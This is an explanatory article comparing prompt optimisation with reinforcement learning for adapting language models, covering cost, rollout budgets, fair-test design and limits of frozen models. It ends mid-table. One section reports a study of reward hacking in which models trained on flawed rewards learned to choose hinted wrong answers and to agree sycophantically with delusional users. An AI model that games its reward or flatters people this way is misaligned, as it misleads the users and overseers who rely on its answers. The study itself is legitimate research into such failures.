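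The training settings leave the question open. Agrawal and colleagues trained rank-16 LoRA adapters with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and tried several values by hand for the learning rate, the KL penalty and the limit on gradient size. It is unclear how many times they updated the weights. A literal reading gives 25 updates, but there were at least 1,200 if each accumulated step covered a single attempt, as the batch size of one per device might suggest.

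Other GRPO runs of a similar size have produced much larger gains. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) describes 30-step runs on Qwen2.5-7B with a batch size of 64 and eight attempts per question, or at most 15,360 rollouts. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 76.4% on mathematics, from 58.2% to 81.9% on commonsense questions, from 46.8% to 57.3% on medical exam questions, and from 57.9% to 63.1% on a pharmaceutical dataset.

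These gains show that 24,000 rollouts can be plenty, but they came from an older model and different tasks, so they don't show that 24,000 should have been enough for HotpotQA. The gains were also largest where the model's perplexity was lowest, meaning where it already predicted the text well. GRPO may help less on a task such as writing a second search query, especially when the prompt hardly explains what a good query is.

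Two facts also support taking the GRPO results seriously. GRPO raised the AIME score by 10.7 points and the PUPA score by 5.8, so the training could improve the model. Ziems and colleagues, whose team overlaps with GEPA's, developed the software for systems with several model calls, so some of GEPA's developers had also worked on the competing method.

The check with full fine-tuning used a two-search version of HoVer in which the model made just one call, to write the second query. It also used different training software and groups of 16 attempts instead of 12. GEPA still led by a similar margin, so neither LoRA nor a fault in the multi-call software is likely to explain GRPO's poor result on HoVer. Agrawal and colleagues didn't report the same check for HotpotQA or IFBench.

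On IFBench, a plausible explanation unrelated to tuning is that GRPO learned to follow the constraints it was trained on without getting better at following new ones. The test contains 58 types of constraint that appear in neither the training nor the validation set, so the validation scores wouldn't have revealed this.

On HotpotQA, GEPA also had the advantage of receiving lists of the missing documents. A more generous GRPO setup could have given partial reward for each relevant document found.

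GRPO also trained with the original prompts, such as the single line for the second query. Most engineers would write better instructions before paying for RL. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) reports RL-only runs, which keep the original prompt throughout, separately from runs that give RL an optimised prompt.

When GEPA optimised prompts for Qwen3-8B, it used Qwen3-8B itself as the reflection model, so the prompts couldn't contain knowledge from a stronger model.

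In this experiment, GEPA beat a plausible but lightly tuned version of GRPO, with at most 150 training questions per task and 24,000 rollouts. The result is useful for anyone with a small dataset and a limited budget. It is much weaker evidence about how well RL could eventually do, since Agrawal and colleagues note that recent GRPO projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

### An $18 prompt against $10,000 of training

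Cai and colleagues make an even more dramatic comparison. For about $18, Training-Free GRPO produced a prompt with which DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus scored 82.7% on AIME 2024. The best of four RL-trained models with 32 billion parameters scored 67.0%, after training that cost about $10,000. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, however, has 671 billion parameters. All the models in this table could run code:

| Model | Adaptation | Learning cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
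|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus (671B) | none | – | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus (671B) | Training-Free GRPO | $18 | 82.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | – | 29.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL (ZeroTIR) | $20,000 | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL (SimpleTIR) | $20,000 | 59.9% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL (ReTool) | $10,000 | 67.0% | 49.3% |
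| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL (AFM) | $10,000 | 66.7% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | none | – | 29.1% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Training-Free GRPO | $4 | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | none | – | 13.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Training-Free GRPO | $3 | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The large model scored 80.0% on AIME 2024 before prompt optimisation, already 13 points more than the best RL-trained model. Prompt optimisation added only 2.7 points to that lead. Renting a strong model can therefore be better than training a weak one. But the comparison is mostly between two models, so it provides very little evidence about whether prompt optimisation or RL improves a given model more.

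The web-search results have the same problem, because the large model was well ahead before prompting. On the WebWalkerQA benchmark, prompting raised DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus from 63.2% to 67.8%, while MiroThinker, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for web research, scored 53.6%.

Among the 32-billion-parameter models, RL raised scores far more than prompting did. On AIME 2024, the prompting method Training-Free GRPO added 4.4 points to Qwen3-32B, while ReTool's RL training added 37.4 to Qwen2.5-32B. On AIME 2025, Training-Free GRPO added 5.9 points, ReTool 26.2 and AFM, which also uses RL, 36.7.

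The two sides of this comparison also differ in more than the training method. The base models belong to different generations, and Qwen3-32B ran with its "thinking" mode switched off. Training-Free GRPO learned from 100 problems, whereas the RL methods typically use thousands. Cai and colleagues also say this kind of RL training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, so some of the gain may not come from RL. But the two models started within half a point of each other on AIME 2024, and RL's gain was more than eight times that of Training-Free GRPO. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

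Prompting cost about 90 cents for each point that Qwen3-32B gained on AIME 2024, while ReTool's training cost about $270 per point. The prompting rate can't be assumed to hold for the other 33 points, which would cost about $30 at that rate. The learning process in the main experiment had only three steps, and nothing in the results suggests that more steps would bring a frozen 32-billion-parameter model close to 67%.

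The dollar figures also measure different things. The $10,000 is the rent for about 20,000 GPU-hours at $0.50 an hour, which Cai and colleagues worked out by replicating ReTool's training. The $18 is what DeepSeek charged in token fees, mostly at its discounted rate for recently processed text, to use a model that someone else had already paid to train.

The trained model is cheaper to run. Cai and colleagues estimate that ReTool's model costs $0.005 per problem on four rented GPUs that handle 400 problems an hour, compared with about $0.02 for the large model with its learned prompt. At those rates, the trained model would make up for its extra learning cost after about 665,000 problems. This calculation assumes the GPUs are always busy and ignores the large model's higher accuracy.

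### Later comparisons

Biddulph and Carroll provide the most useful independent test, although their subject was reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They gave GEPA and RL three tasks with deliberate flaws:

- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions come with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earns the reward on those questions by choosing it.
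- In Targeted Sycophancy, the model earns reward for agreeing with a delusional idea if the user seems to trust AI.
- In Word Chain, the model builds a chain of words and has to criticise its own answer, but honest criticism can lower its score.

Biddulph and Carroll used both GEPA and RL to adapt Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran GEPA with three random seeds for each of three reflecting models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. GEPA usually ended below RL, and on two of the three tasks none of its prompts fully matched RL. The exception was presumably Hinted MMLU, where they describe GEPA as effective. RL needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to Qwen as GEPA did before RL's score levelled off. That count excludes GEPA's calls to the reflecting models, which are more expensive but called much less often.

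In some ways, this is a fairer test than the original. The basic version of GEPA received the rewards and the text of the attempts but no written feedback from the scorer, so both methods got the same information from the scorer. GEPA also had help from far stronger models, which should have given it an advantage.

The choice of tasks probably hurt GEPA, though. The reflecting models seemed to avoid recommending ways to exploit a flawed reward, likely because of their safety training. Biddulph and Carroll therefore asked for such strategies outright, and in further runs they also showed the reflecting model high-scoring answers from an RL-trained model. These changes raised GEPA's final score significantly on at least one task. Even with both, prompts fell short of RL on two tasks, so this avoidance can't be the whole explanation. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that GEPA may explore less well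 because it makes a few large changes to a prompt, while RL makes many small changes to the weights. Some GEPA runs also failed to find a good prompt, which lowered the average.

*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) tests a simpler optimiser that repeatedly revises one prompt, using a teacher model that reads the results of each attempt. The optimiser matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. In interactive games it was broadly competitive with GEPA, but GRPO did better on some games less suited to prompt optimisation, so a better prompt optimiser doesn't always close the gap with RL.

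Neither of these is a strict replication. As of December 2026, no independent team seems to have published a rerun of GEPA's six tasks with a more carefully tuned GRPO, which would settle most of the doubts about the original.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests separating three questions when comparisons like these disagree: whether any prompt can produce the desired behaviour, how efficiently the optimiser finds that prompt, and how much information the feedback provides. When RL beats GEPA, for example, a good prompt may still exist that GEPA's search missed.

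### What a fair test would hold equal

The three main comparisons each leave something important unmatched:

| Condition | Agrawal and colleagues | Cai and colleagues, 32B models | Biddulph and Carroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Same | Different | Same |
| Training problems | Same | 100 for prompting, typically thousands for RL | Same tasks |
| Feedback | Scores for GRPO, scores and text for GEPA | Rewards for RL, written comparisons and correct answers for prompting | Rewards for both in basic GEPA |
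| Reflecting model | The model being adapted | The model being adapted | Three frontier models |
| Budget | GRPO used about 6 times as many rollouts | $4 for prompting, $10,000 or more for RL | RL used 20 to 160 times as many calls |
| Repeated learning runs | One score published per task | One score published per model | Three seeds per reflecting model |

Matching the starting model and the test questions is easy. Zhou and Cheng did both when comparing GEPA with Direct Preference Optimization, which changes the weights using pairs of better and worse answers but has no RL loop. Matching the feedback is harder, because GRPO cannot learn directly from a list of missing documents. An experimenter could turn the list into partial rewards, use an RL method that learns from text, or withhold the text from the prompt optimiser. A strong reflecting model raises a similar problem, since it can add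 its own knowledge to the prompt. A fair comparison would need to give the RL run some access to the same model, perhaps by training on its answers first.

*P²O* sets a good precedent for matching budgets. Its cap on rollouts for prompt search includes validation runs and calls to a separate reflecting model, so its budget match with plain GRPO is complete. Comparing methods at a single budget can still mislead if one learns quickly and then stops while the other keeps improving, so a fair test would use several budgets. It would also give each method the same number of tuning runs, because an experimenter who knows one method well can easily leave the other badly tuned.

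*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) has a more careful design, though it compares two ways of changing weights. One is GRPO, and the other is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method that trains a model on its own successful attempts. Both methods used the same prompts and the same automatic checker, with three seeds each, and in two of the three main comparisons they also used the same number of rollouts. The experimenters fixed their hypotheses, predictions and criterion for success before any training. GRPO won by 8.4 to 10.9 points. Contrary to one prediction, carefully selected prompts didn't help rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The experiment covers only one artificial counting task and one small model, but within those limits the set-up is much less likely to explain the result.

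The test set also has to be large enough. If two methods each score around 50% and their mistakes are unrelated, a 5-point difference reaches two standard errors at about 800 questions. Fewer questions are enough if both methods tend to fail on the same ones and the analysis compares them question by question. None of the six tests in the GEPA experiment had more than 300 questions.

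## At what budget does reinforcement learning overtake?

Published results don't establish a single budget at which RL overtakes prompt optimisation. On two small physics puzzles, GRPO overtook a library of written advice within a few hundred rollouts. On two larger tasks, RL started behind an optimised prompt but had overtaken it by 77,000 rollouts on one and 128,000 on the other.

The larger tasks come from *Learning, Fast and Slow*, which is mainly about training prompts and weights together but also reports results for each method alone. Lakshya Agrawal, who led the work on GEPA, is a joint first author. Four other authors helped develop ScaleRL, a recipe for very large RL runs, so the team had experience with both methods. They make a more modest claim for prompt optimisation than the one in the GEPA paper, writing that it typically can't match the gains from changing the weights.

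### CodeIO and HoVer-hard

In CodeIO, the model predicts what a Python function will return. In HoVer-hard, it reads a claim and a summary of one search, then writes a single further query to find the missing Wikipedia articles. Both experiments used Qwen3-8B:

| Task | Original model | Optimised prompt | RL | Prompt's share of RL's gain | RL rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 22.8% | 30.2% | 41.4% | 40% | about 282,000 |
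| HoVer-hard | 2.6% | 10.1% | 19.7% | 44% | up to about 77,000 |

The prompt achieved its share with far fewer rollouts. Each RL step used eight attempts at each of 32 problems, or 256 rollouts. GEPA made one pass on the original model, apparently with a limit of 960 scored attempts, which is fewer than four RL steps use. After four steps, RL was still in its ten-step warm-up, during which the learning rate gradually rises, so the prompt was almost certainly ahead at that budget.

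RL's scores give an upper limit on the number of rollouts it needs to overtake the prompt. On CodeIO, RL had reached 39.7% by step 500, or 128,000 rollouts. By then it had made 90% of the gain it would make by step 1,100, and the last 154,000 rollouts added less than two points. The HoVer-hard figure of 77,000 rollouts appears to come from a comparison that used 300-step runs. RL may have overtaken the prompt long before either limit.

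The HoVer-hard comparison slightly overstates RL's lead, because 19.7% is the best of many checkpoints. In a separate test with eight attempts at each of 221 problems, RL scored 16.4%. The frozen model scored 10.6% with a prompt taken from the joint training, so RL led by about 6 points instead of nearly 10. That prompt had been optimised much more than the one that scored 10.1%, which suggests that a longer prompt search would have added little. This evidence is indirect, though, because the joint training tuned the prompt for a model whose weights kept changing.

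### Why does HoVer-hard reverse the HoVer result?

GEPA beat GRPO by almost 14 points on HoVer, yet RL beat GEPA on HoVer-hard with the same base model. Both methods performed differently from before. RL gained five times as much as it had on HoVer, and the prompt gained less than half as much:

| | HoVer, in GEPA's experiments | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 35.3% | 2.6% |
| Gain from prompt optimisation | 17.0 points | 7.5 points |
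| Gain from RL | 3.3 points | 17.1 points |
| RL rollouts | 24,000 | up to about 77,000 |
| Problems and attempts per RL step | 4 problems, 12 attempts each | 32 problems, 8 attempts each |
| Rollouts for prompt search | 7,051 | apparently up to 960 |
| What the model does | several calls, with up to three searches | writes one search query |
| Reflecting model | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 |

The larger RL budget is the most obvious explanation. This kind of training can keep improving well beyond 24,000 rollouts, as it did in the CodeIO run and in a HoVer-hard run with the larger Qwen3-32B, which reached its best score at step 280, after about 72,000 rollouts. But neither run shows what Qwen3-8B would have scored on HoVer-hard after 24,000 rollouts.

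The RL recipe also changed. Agrawal and colleagues used GRPO with LoRA adapters. *Learning, Fast and Slow* keeps GRPO's groups but replaces its clipping rule with CISPO, which limits how strongly a token can influence an update without dropping the token. It also omits the KL penalty and uses eight times as many problems per update. Any of these changes could have helped, and the experiments don't separate their effects from that of the larger budget.

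The simpler task is a weaker explanation. GEPA kept its lead in the two-search check on HoVer, where the model also wrote only the second query. Having a single call therefore doesn't by itself put RL ahead, even if it seems natural that GEPA would do better with several prompts to improve.

If anything, choosing hard problems should have slowed RL down. If the model had a 2.6% chance on every problem, 81% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success and so provide no learning signal. The filtering could still have hurt prompt optimisation by removing problems that a better-worded instruction would have solved. The paper doesn't explain how the hard problems were chosen, so it's unclear whether this happened.

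GEPA may also have had less to add to the starting prompt. On HoVer-hard, that prompt already specified that the query should find the additional articles needed to check the claim, while the equivalent prompt in GEPA's HotpotQA system only named the input and output fields. But GEPA had a much stronger reflecting model on HoVer-hard, which should have helped it.

RL beat prompt optimisation on HoVer-hard with more rollouts and a different recipe. The reasons have not been established, but the budget and the recipe together seem the most likely explanation for RL's larger gain. Running the newer recipe on the original HoVer problems, and checking its score at both 24,000 and 77,000 rollouts, would help to separate the effects of budget and recipe.

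### Estimating a ceiling from a learning curve

RL scores depend on when training stops, so researchers also try to estimate the score that a run is approaching. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, do this by fitting an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the scores so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the asymptote, the ceiling the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

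The same formula shows when RL should overtake a prompt. Let P be the prompt's score and f = (P − R₀) / (A − R₀), the prompt's gain as a share of RL's eventual gain. Setting R(C) equal to P gives:

C = C_mid × (f / (1 − f))^(1/B)

RL matches the prompt exactly at C_mid if f is one half, and never matches it if the prompt scores above RL's ceiling. *Learning, Fast and Slow* estimates RL's ceiling at 43.0% on CodeIO and 17.3% on HoVer-hard, so f is about 0.37 on CodeIO and 0.51 on HoVer-hard. On the fitted curves, RL would therefore match the prompt after about half of its eventual gain on HoVer-hard and just over a third on CodeIO.

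Khatri and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 steps, they had the model attempt each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times. Their fits usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise quickly and less predictably. They tried a grid of values for A and C_mid, fitted B for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

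In the largest run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, where 1 would mean solving every problem on every attempt. The run continued for another 50,000 GPU-hours and levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0. Three repeated runs of the ScaleRL recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so the paper treats differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

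They also found that RL has no universal ceiling, because changes to the recipe or the model can raise it:

| Run | C_mid, in GPU-hours | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

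The run with longer answers learned slowly at first but later overtook the standard run. According to the fitted curves, the longer-answer run had made only 18% of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the standard run had made 79% of its own. Someone comparing the two runs at that point would have chosen the wrong RL recipe, and a comparison of prompting with RL can also give the wrong result if it stops too early.

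In these runs, the standard recipe used 768 rollouts per step, and 1,000 steps took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours. Its C_mid of 2,542 GPU-hours therefore corresponds to about 1.3 million rollouts. The 24,000 rollouts in GEPA's comparison would have lasted only 31 steps, less than a third of the learning-rate warm-up. A broad set of mathematics problems probably needs much more training than one specialised task, so this doesn't show that 24,000 rollouts were too few for HotpotQA or HoVer, but it does make GEPA's comparison weak evidence about RL's ceiling.

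Estimated ceilings are less reliable for smaller runs. On HoVer-hard, the fitted ceiling for RL is 17.3%, yet its best measured checkpoint scored 19.7%. Noise could account for most of this gap. If each check used the same 221 problems as the separate test, with four attempts at each, the standard error from sampling the answers would be up to 1.3 points at an accuracy of 18%. The highest of 15 readings on a flat curve could then be about 2 points above the true level on average. Accuracy may also have peaked and then fallen, which a rising sigmoid can't represent.

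The same problem occurred with Qwen3-32B, where RL's fitted ceiling of 19.9% was below its best checkpoint's score of 21.0%. The fit for joint training could not fall below its best checkpoint's score of 22.3%. Applying the same rule to RL would reduce the gap between the two ceilings from 2.4 points to 1.3. With Qwen3-8B, the estimated gap was 7.7 points in the main HoVer-hard experiment but 2.1 in a comparison limited to 300 steps, with less frequent prompt updates. These ceilings are too uncertain to establish differences of a few points. RL's lead over the optimised prompt on HoVer-hard is more certain, since both RL figures, 17.3% and 19.7%, are well above the prompt's 10.1%.

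A run may also stop before any ceiling is visible. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the flat part of the sigmoid usually appears only late in training, which most runs with limited computing do not reach. It compares the sigmoid with a simpler law in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time the computing doubles. That law has no ceiling, yet both fitted the observed scores with an average R² above 0.99. Predictions were highly reliable up to twice the observed computing in mathematics, but varied more on coding and planning. By that standard, even a good fit to 24,000 rollouts would be weak evidence about performance beyond 48,000.

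### A crossover after a few hundred rollouts

RL doesn't always need tens of thousands of rollouts to overtake prompt optimisation. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with HExA, a method that builds a library of written skills for a frozen model. The model solves simulated physics puzzles by placing a ball so that the resulting collisions achieve a goal. It has up to 25 turns per puzzle to inspect the scene and run trial simulations. After every three puzzles, a language model compares the successful and failed attempts and updates a limited list of strategies and common mistakes. The highest-rated entries go into the prompt for the next puzzles.

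A capable model can gain a lot from a few attempts. On a difficult level called Catapult, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11.0% of new puzzles when it could experiment but had no library. A library built from about 50 training puzzles raised this to 82.7%.

The comparison with GRPO used a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-3B, on two easier levels. GRPO made four attempts at each of 50 training puzzles in every epoch, or full pass through the set:

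| Method | Rollouts | Down to Earth | Two Body Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill library | 51 | 23.3% | 12% |
| GRPO, before training | 0 | 6% | 4% |
| GRPO, epoch 1 | 200 | 20% | 6% |
| GRPO, epoch 2 | 400 | 16% | 22% |
| GRPO, epoch 3 | 600 | 18% | 20% |
| GRPO, epoch 4 | 800 | 54% | 26% |
| GRPO, epoch 5 | 1,000 | 100% | 22% |
| GRPO, epoch 7 | 1,400 | 100% | 56% |
| GRPO, epoch 10 | 2,000 | 100% | 40% |

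(The 51 rollouts are the published total, although the breakdown given for it, 5 for a warm start and 17 rounds of 3, adds up to 56.)

Chandra and colleagues estimate that GRPO caught up at 3.2 times the library's budget on Down to Earth and 1.5 times on Two Body Problem. They measure budget in training puzzles seen, but GRPO attempted each puzzle four times. In rollouts, it caught up after about 640 on Down to Earth and 300 on Two Body Problem, roughly 13 and 6 times the library's 51.

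The evidence for the skill library's early lead is weak. Each GRPO score comes from only 50 test puzzles, so the difference between 20% and 23.3% on Down to Earth is less than two puzzles. The two methods also used different test puzzles, and the GRPO figures come from single runs. The later difference on Down to Earth is far too large to be luck, since GRPO solved every test puzzle from epoch 5 onwards. GRPO was less stable on Two Body Problem, where it reached 56% and then fell to 40%.

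The small model probably also limited the library's performance, because it had to both write the advice and follow it. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same method reached 82.7% on Down to Earth and 50.0% on Two Body Problem. There was no GRPO run with that model, but RL would have needed a much higher score to overtake the library.

GRPO with the finished library as a fixed prompt reached 100% on Two Body Problem by epoch 4, which GRPO alone never did, but it learned more slowly than GRPO alone on Down to Earth.

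### Few examples can still mean many rollouts

GRPO's ten epochs used only 50 training puzzles but 2,000 rollouts, or 40 attempts at each puzzle. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that RL on just one example can substantially improve reasoning, and can even match RL on thousands. Scores on other problems kept rising after the model had mastered the training example, and the improvement carried over to other subjects. The paper's explanation is that the base model already had the ability, and that exploring a very small amount of data was enough to bring it out.

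One problem can support a long training run if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. At a 50% success rate, 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both outcomes. After each update the model answers a little differently, so it can learn something new from the same problem.

The number of rollouts depends on the batch size and the number of steps, whether or not the problems repeat. If a trainer filled all 32 places in a HoVer-hard batch with copies of one problem and made eight attempts per copy, 300 steps would still take 76,800 rollouts. Using one example saves the work of collecting and labelling others, which can be valuable when experts have to write the answers, but the attempts still take just as much compute.

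Having many examples doesn't guarantee quick learning either. In another experiment in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 4-billion-parameter model had to find a path through a network where only one of the 25 branches from the starting point led to the destination. It had 10,000 training examples, but before training it failed all 16 attempts at each of 50 test problems. With RL alone, its success rate stayed near zero for roughly 250 steps, or 64,000 rollouts, because it had almost no successes to learn from.

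## What limits a model whose weights are frozen?

On HoVer-hard, Qwen3-8B scored 10.1% with the best prompt GEPA found, while RL was heading for about 17.3%. GEPA may have missed a better prompt. It is also possible that no prompt could raise the frozen model to 17.3%, in which case a longer search would waste money.

### The search gap and the expressiveness gap

A frozen model's performance ceiling is the highest expected score that any prompt could give it. Write J(Π) for the expected score with prompts Π, Π̂ for the prompts that the optimiser found, and J_RL for the expected score after RL:

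J* = maximum of J(Π) over all prompts Π

search gap = J* − J(Π̂)

expressiveness gap = J_RL − J*

The two gaps add up to J_RL − J(Π̂), and experiments measure only this sum, because nobody knows J* for a real model. On HoVer-hard the sum is 7.2 points, and the published scores don't show how it divides between the two gaps. If the best possible prompt scored 17%, nearly all of it would be a search gap, but if that prompt scored 11%, the search gap would be under one point and a better optimiser would help very little.

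Finding a better prompt shows that there was a search gap. On HotpotQA, GEPA's prompts scored 7 points higher than MIPROv2's, so MIPROv2's search gap was at least 7 points. GRPO scored lower than both, so the expressiveness gap measured against that GRPO run is negative. Failing to find a better prompt is weak evidence that none exists, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10^103 prompts of 20 tokens.

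Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, even for a task with a single question, which means no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Their proof uses transformers built to encode hard logic puzzles, so it doesn't show how far the prompts found by search fall short of the best one for an ordinary model and task.

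### Why a prefix can't redirect attention

Most language models are transformers, in which each token gathers information from earlier tokens through attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens to these weights when a prompt comes before the input. Let A_ij be the weight that token i gives to token j of the input, and let a be the share of token i's attention that the prompt takes:

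new A_ij = (1 − a) × A_ij

Suppose an attention head divides a token's attention 60%, 30% and 10% among three words. If the prompt takes 40% of the total, the shares fall to 36%, 18% and 6%, but the ratio is still 6:3:1. Fine-tuning can change the ratio because it changes the matrices that produce the attention weights. The prompt can only mix its own information into the head's output.

This result is exact only for a single layer. The blended output feeds into the next layer, so a prompt can change attention there, though less freely than fine-tuning can.

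Petrov and colleagues tested the idea on tiny transformers. They used prefix-tuning, which inserts trainable vectors before the input at every layer and can do anything that a text prompt can:

| What the model had learned | New task | With a trained prefix | With changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% | 85% |
| Sorting both ways, adding 1, adding 2 | Any one of these four on demand | 90–98% | High |
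| The same four skills | Sorting in ascending order, then adding 1 | 93% | – |
| The same four skills | Counting how often each number occurs | 0% | 92% |

The prefix could select or combine existing skills, but it couldn't create a new one. In the counting test, a LoRA adapter with exactly as many trainable parameters as the prefix reached the 92%, so the prefix didn't fail because it was too small. The adapter changed only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and left the attention matrices unchanged. The fixed attention ratios therefore can't fully explain the prefix's failure.

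These models are far simpler than Qwen3-8B, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large models. A large model can also write out intermediate steps, and each step becomes new text for it to attend to. If it can sort a list in ascending order and reverse a list, a prompt can get it to sort in descending order by asking for those two steps in order.

### Why the theory gives no number for a real model

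Other proofs seem to point the opposite way. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) shows that a single fixed-size transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The transformer works like a computer's processor and the prompt like its program. Petrov and colleagues mention a similar result from their later work and see no contradiction, since a transformer built for this purpose never needs to change its attention.

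But these proofs are about transformers designed to be programmable. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that such constructions don't capture how pretrained models behave. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that even a transformer with random rather than specially designed weights can approximate a wide class of functions. The proof uses soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed in place of words. Very few such lists correspond to actual words, so we can conclude little from it about GEPA's text prompts.

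For text, Yu and colleagues show that for some sets of questions, every transformer has a set of answers that no prompt of reasonable length can make it give reliably. Part of the reason is that there are fewer short prompts than possible long answers. But this result concerns arbitrary answers, and the answers people want from a model usually follow a pattern it has seen before.

They also calculate how many examples guarantee that a prompt's success carries over to new questions. For a 1,000-token prompt, a vocabulary of 150,000 and 150 training questions, the formula gives an upper limit of 25 on the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new questions, though the largest possible gap is 1. Guaranteeing a gap below 5 percentage points requires about 38 million examples. GEPA's prompts did well on new questions after training on 150, so the guarantee is far too cautious to use for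 planning.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to describing ordinary prompting. It treats a pretrained model as an ideal predictor that has seen many tasks and uses the prompt to infer which one it now faces. In the paper's experiments, each task is to predict the next flip of a coin, and the coin's bias varies between tasks. An ideal model that has seen every bias equally often predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips.

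A prompt that lists typical flips can adapt this model to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Two heads in ten flips bring the predicted probability of heads to 25%, and 20 heads in 100 bring it to 20.6%. A long enough prompt can bring it arbitrarily close to 20%.

Now suppose the coin's bias is always either 20% or 80%, with both equally likely. After ten heads in a row, the right probability of another head is 80%, but the unprompted model predicts 92%. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails could correct that figure, but it would make the model react too slowly to the first few flips. No list of flips can convey that only two biases are possible. Even soft prompts failed to make the model optimal here, but changing the weights could.

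A language model's vocabulary includes more than heads and tails, so a prompt could describe the two coins in words. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to say what counts as a new task for a large model, because nobody knows exactly which tasks its training covered. Under their account, a prompt should work well when it identifies one task from the model's training, and may fail when the task is really new.

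### Does RL go beyond the base model?

If RL mostly makes a model use abilities it already has, a prompt might achieve something similar. If RL creates new abilities, the expressiveness gap between prompting and RL is probably larger. To test whether RL creates new abilities, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with k as high as 1,024 in some tests.

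The RL-trained models beat the base models with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes correct answers more likely but narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%, because 256 attempts now have only about a 23% chance of solving the second problem at least once.

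With so many attempts, a model may guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) ruled out guessing by using formal proofs, which a computer checks line by line. GRPO raised the success rate when the model had up to 16 attempts at each problem, but with many more attempts the trained model did worse than the original. GRPO usually made a correct proof more likely if the model already favoured it, but almost never did so for the rarest correct proofs.

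They then reduced the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter, depending on how likely the model already was to write it. This substantially improved success with many attempts but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. Over one pass through 9,600 training theorems, the original model solved 7,707, standard GRPO 7,860 and the best modified version 8,065. So at least some of the narrowing comes from the usual training method and isn't inherent in RL.

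Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why the usual recipe does this. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is RL in which a program checks the answers.) If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers more alike. Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), mostly trains on problems that the model rarely or never solves. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

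| Test | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Base | 64.5% | 88.2% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
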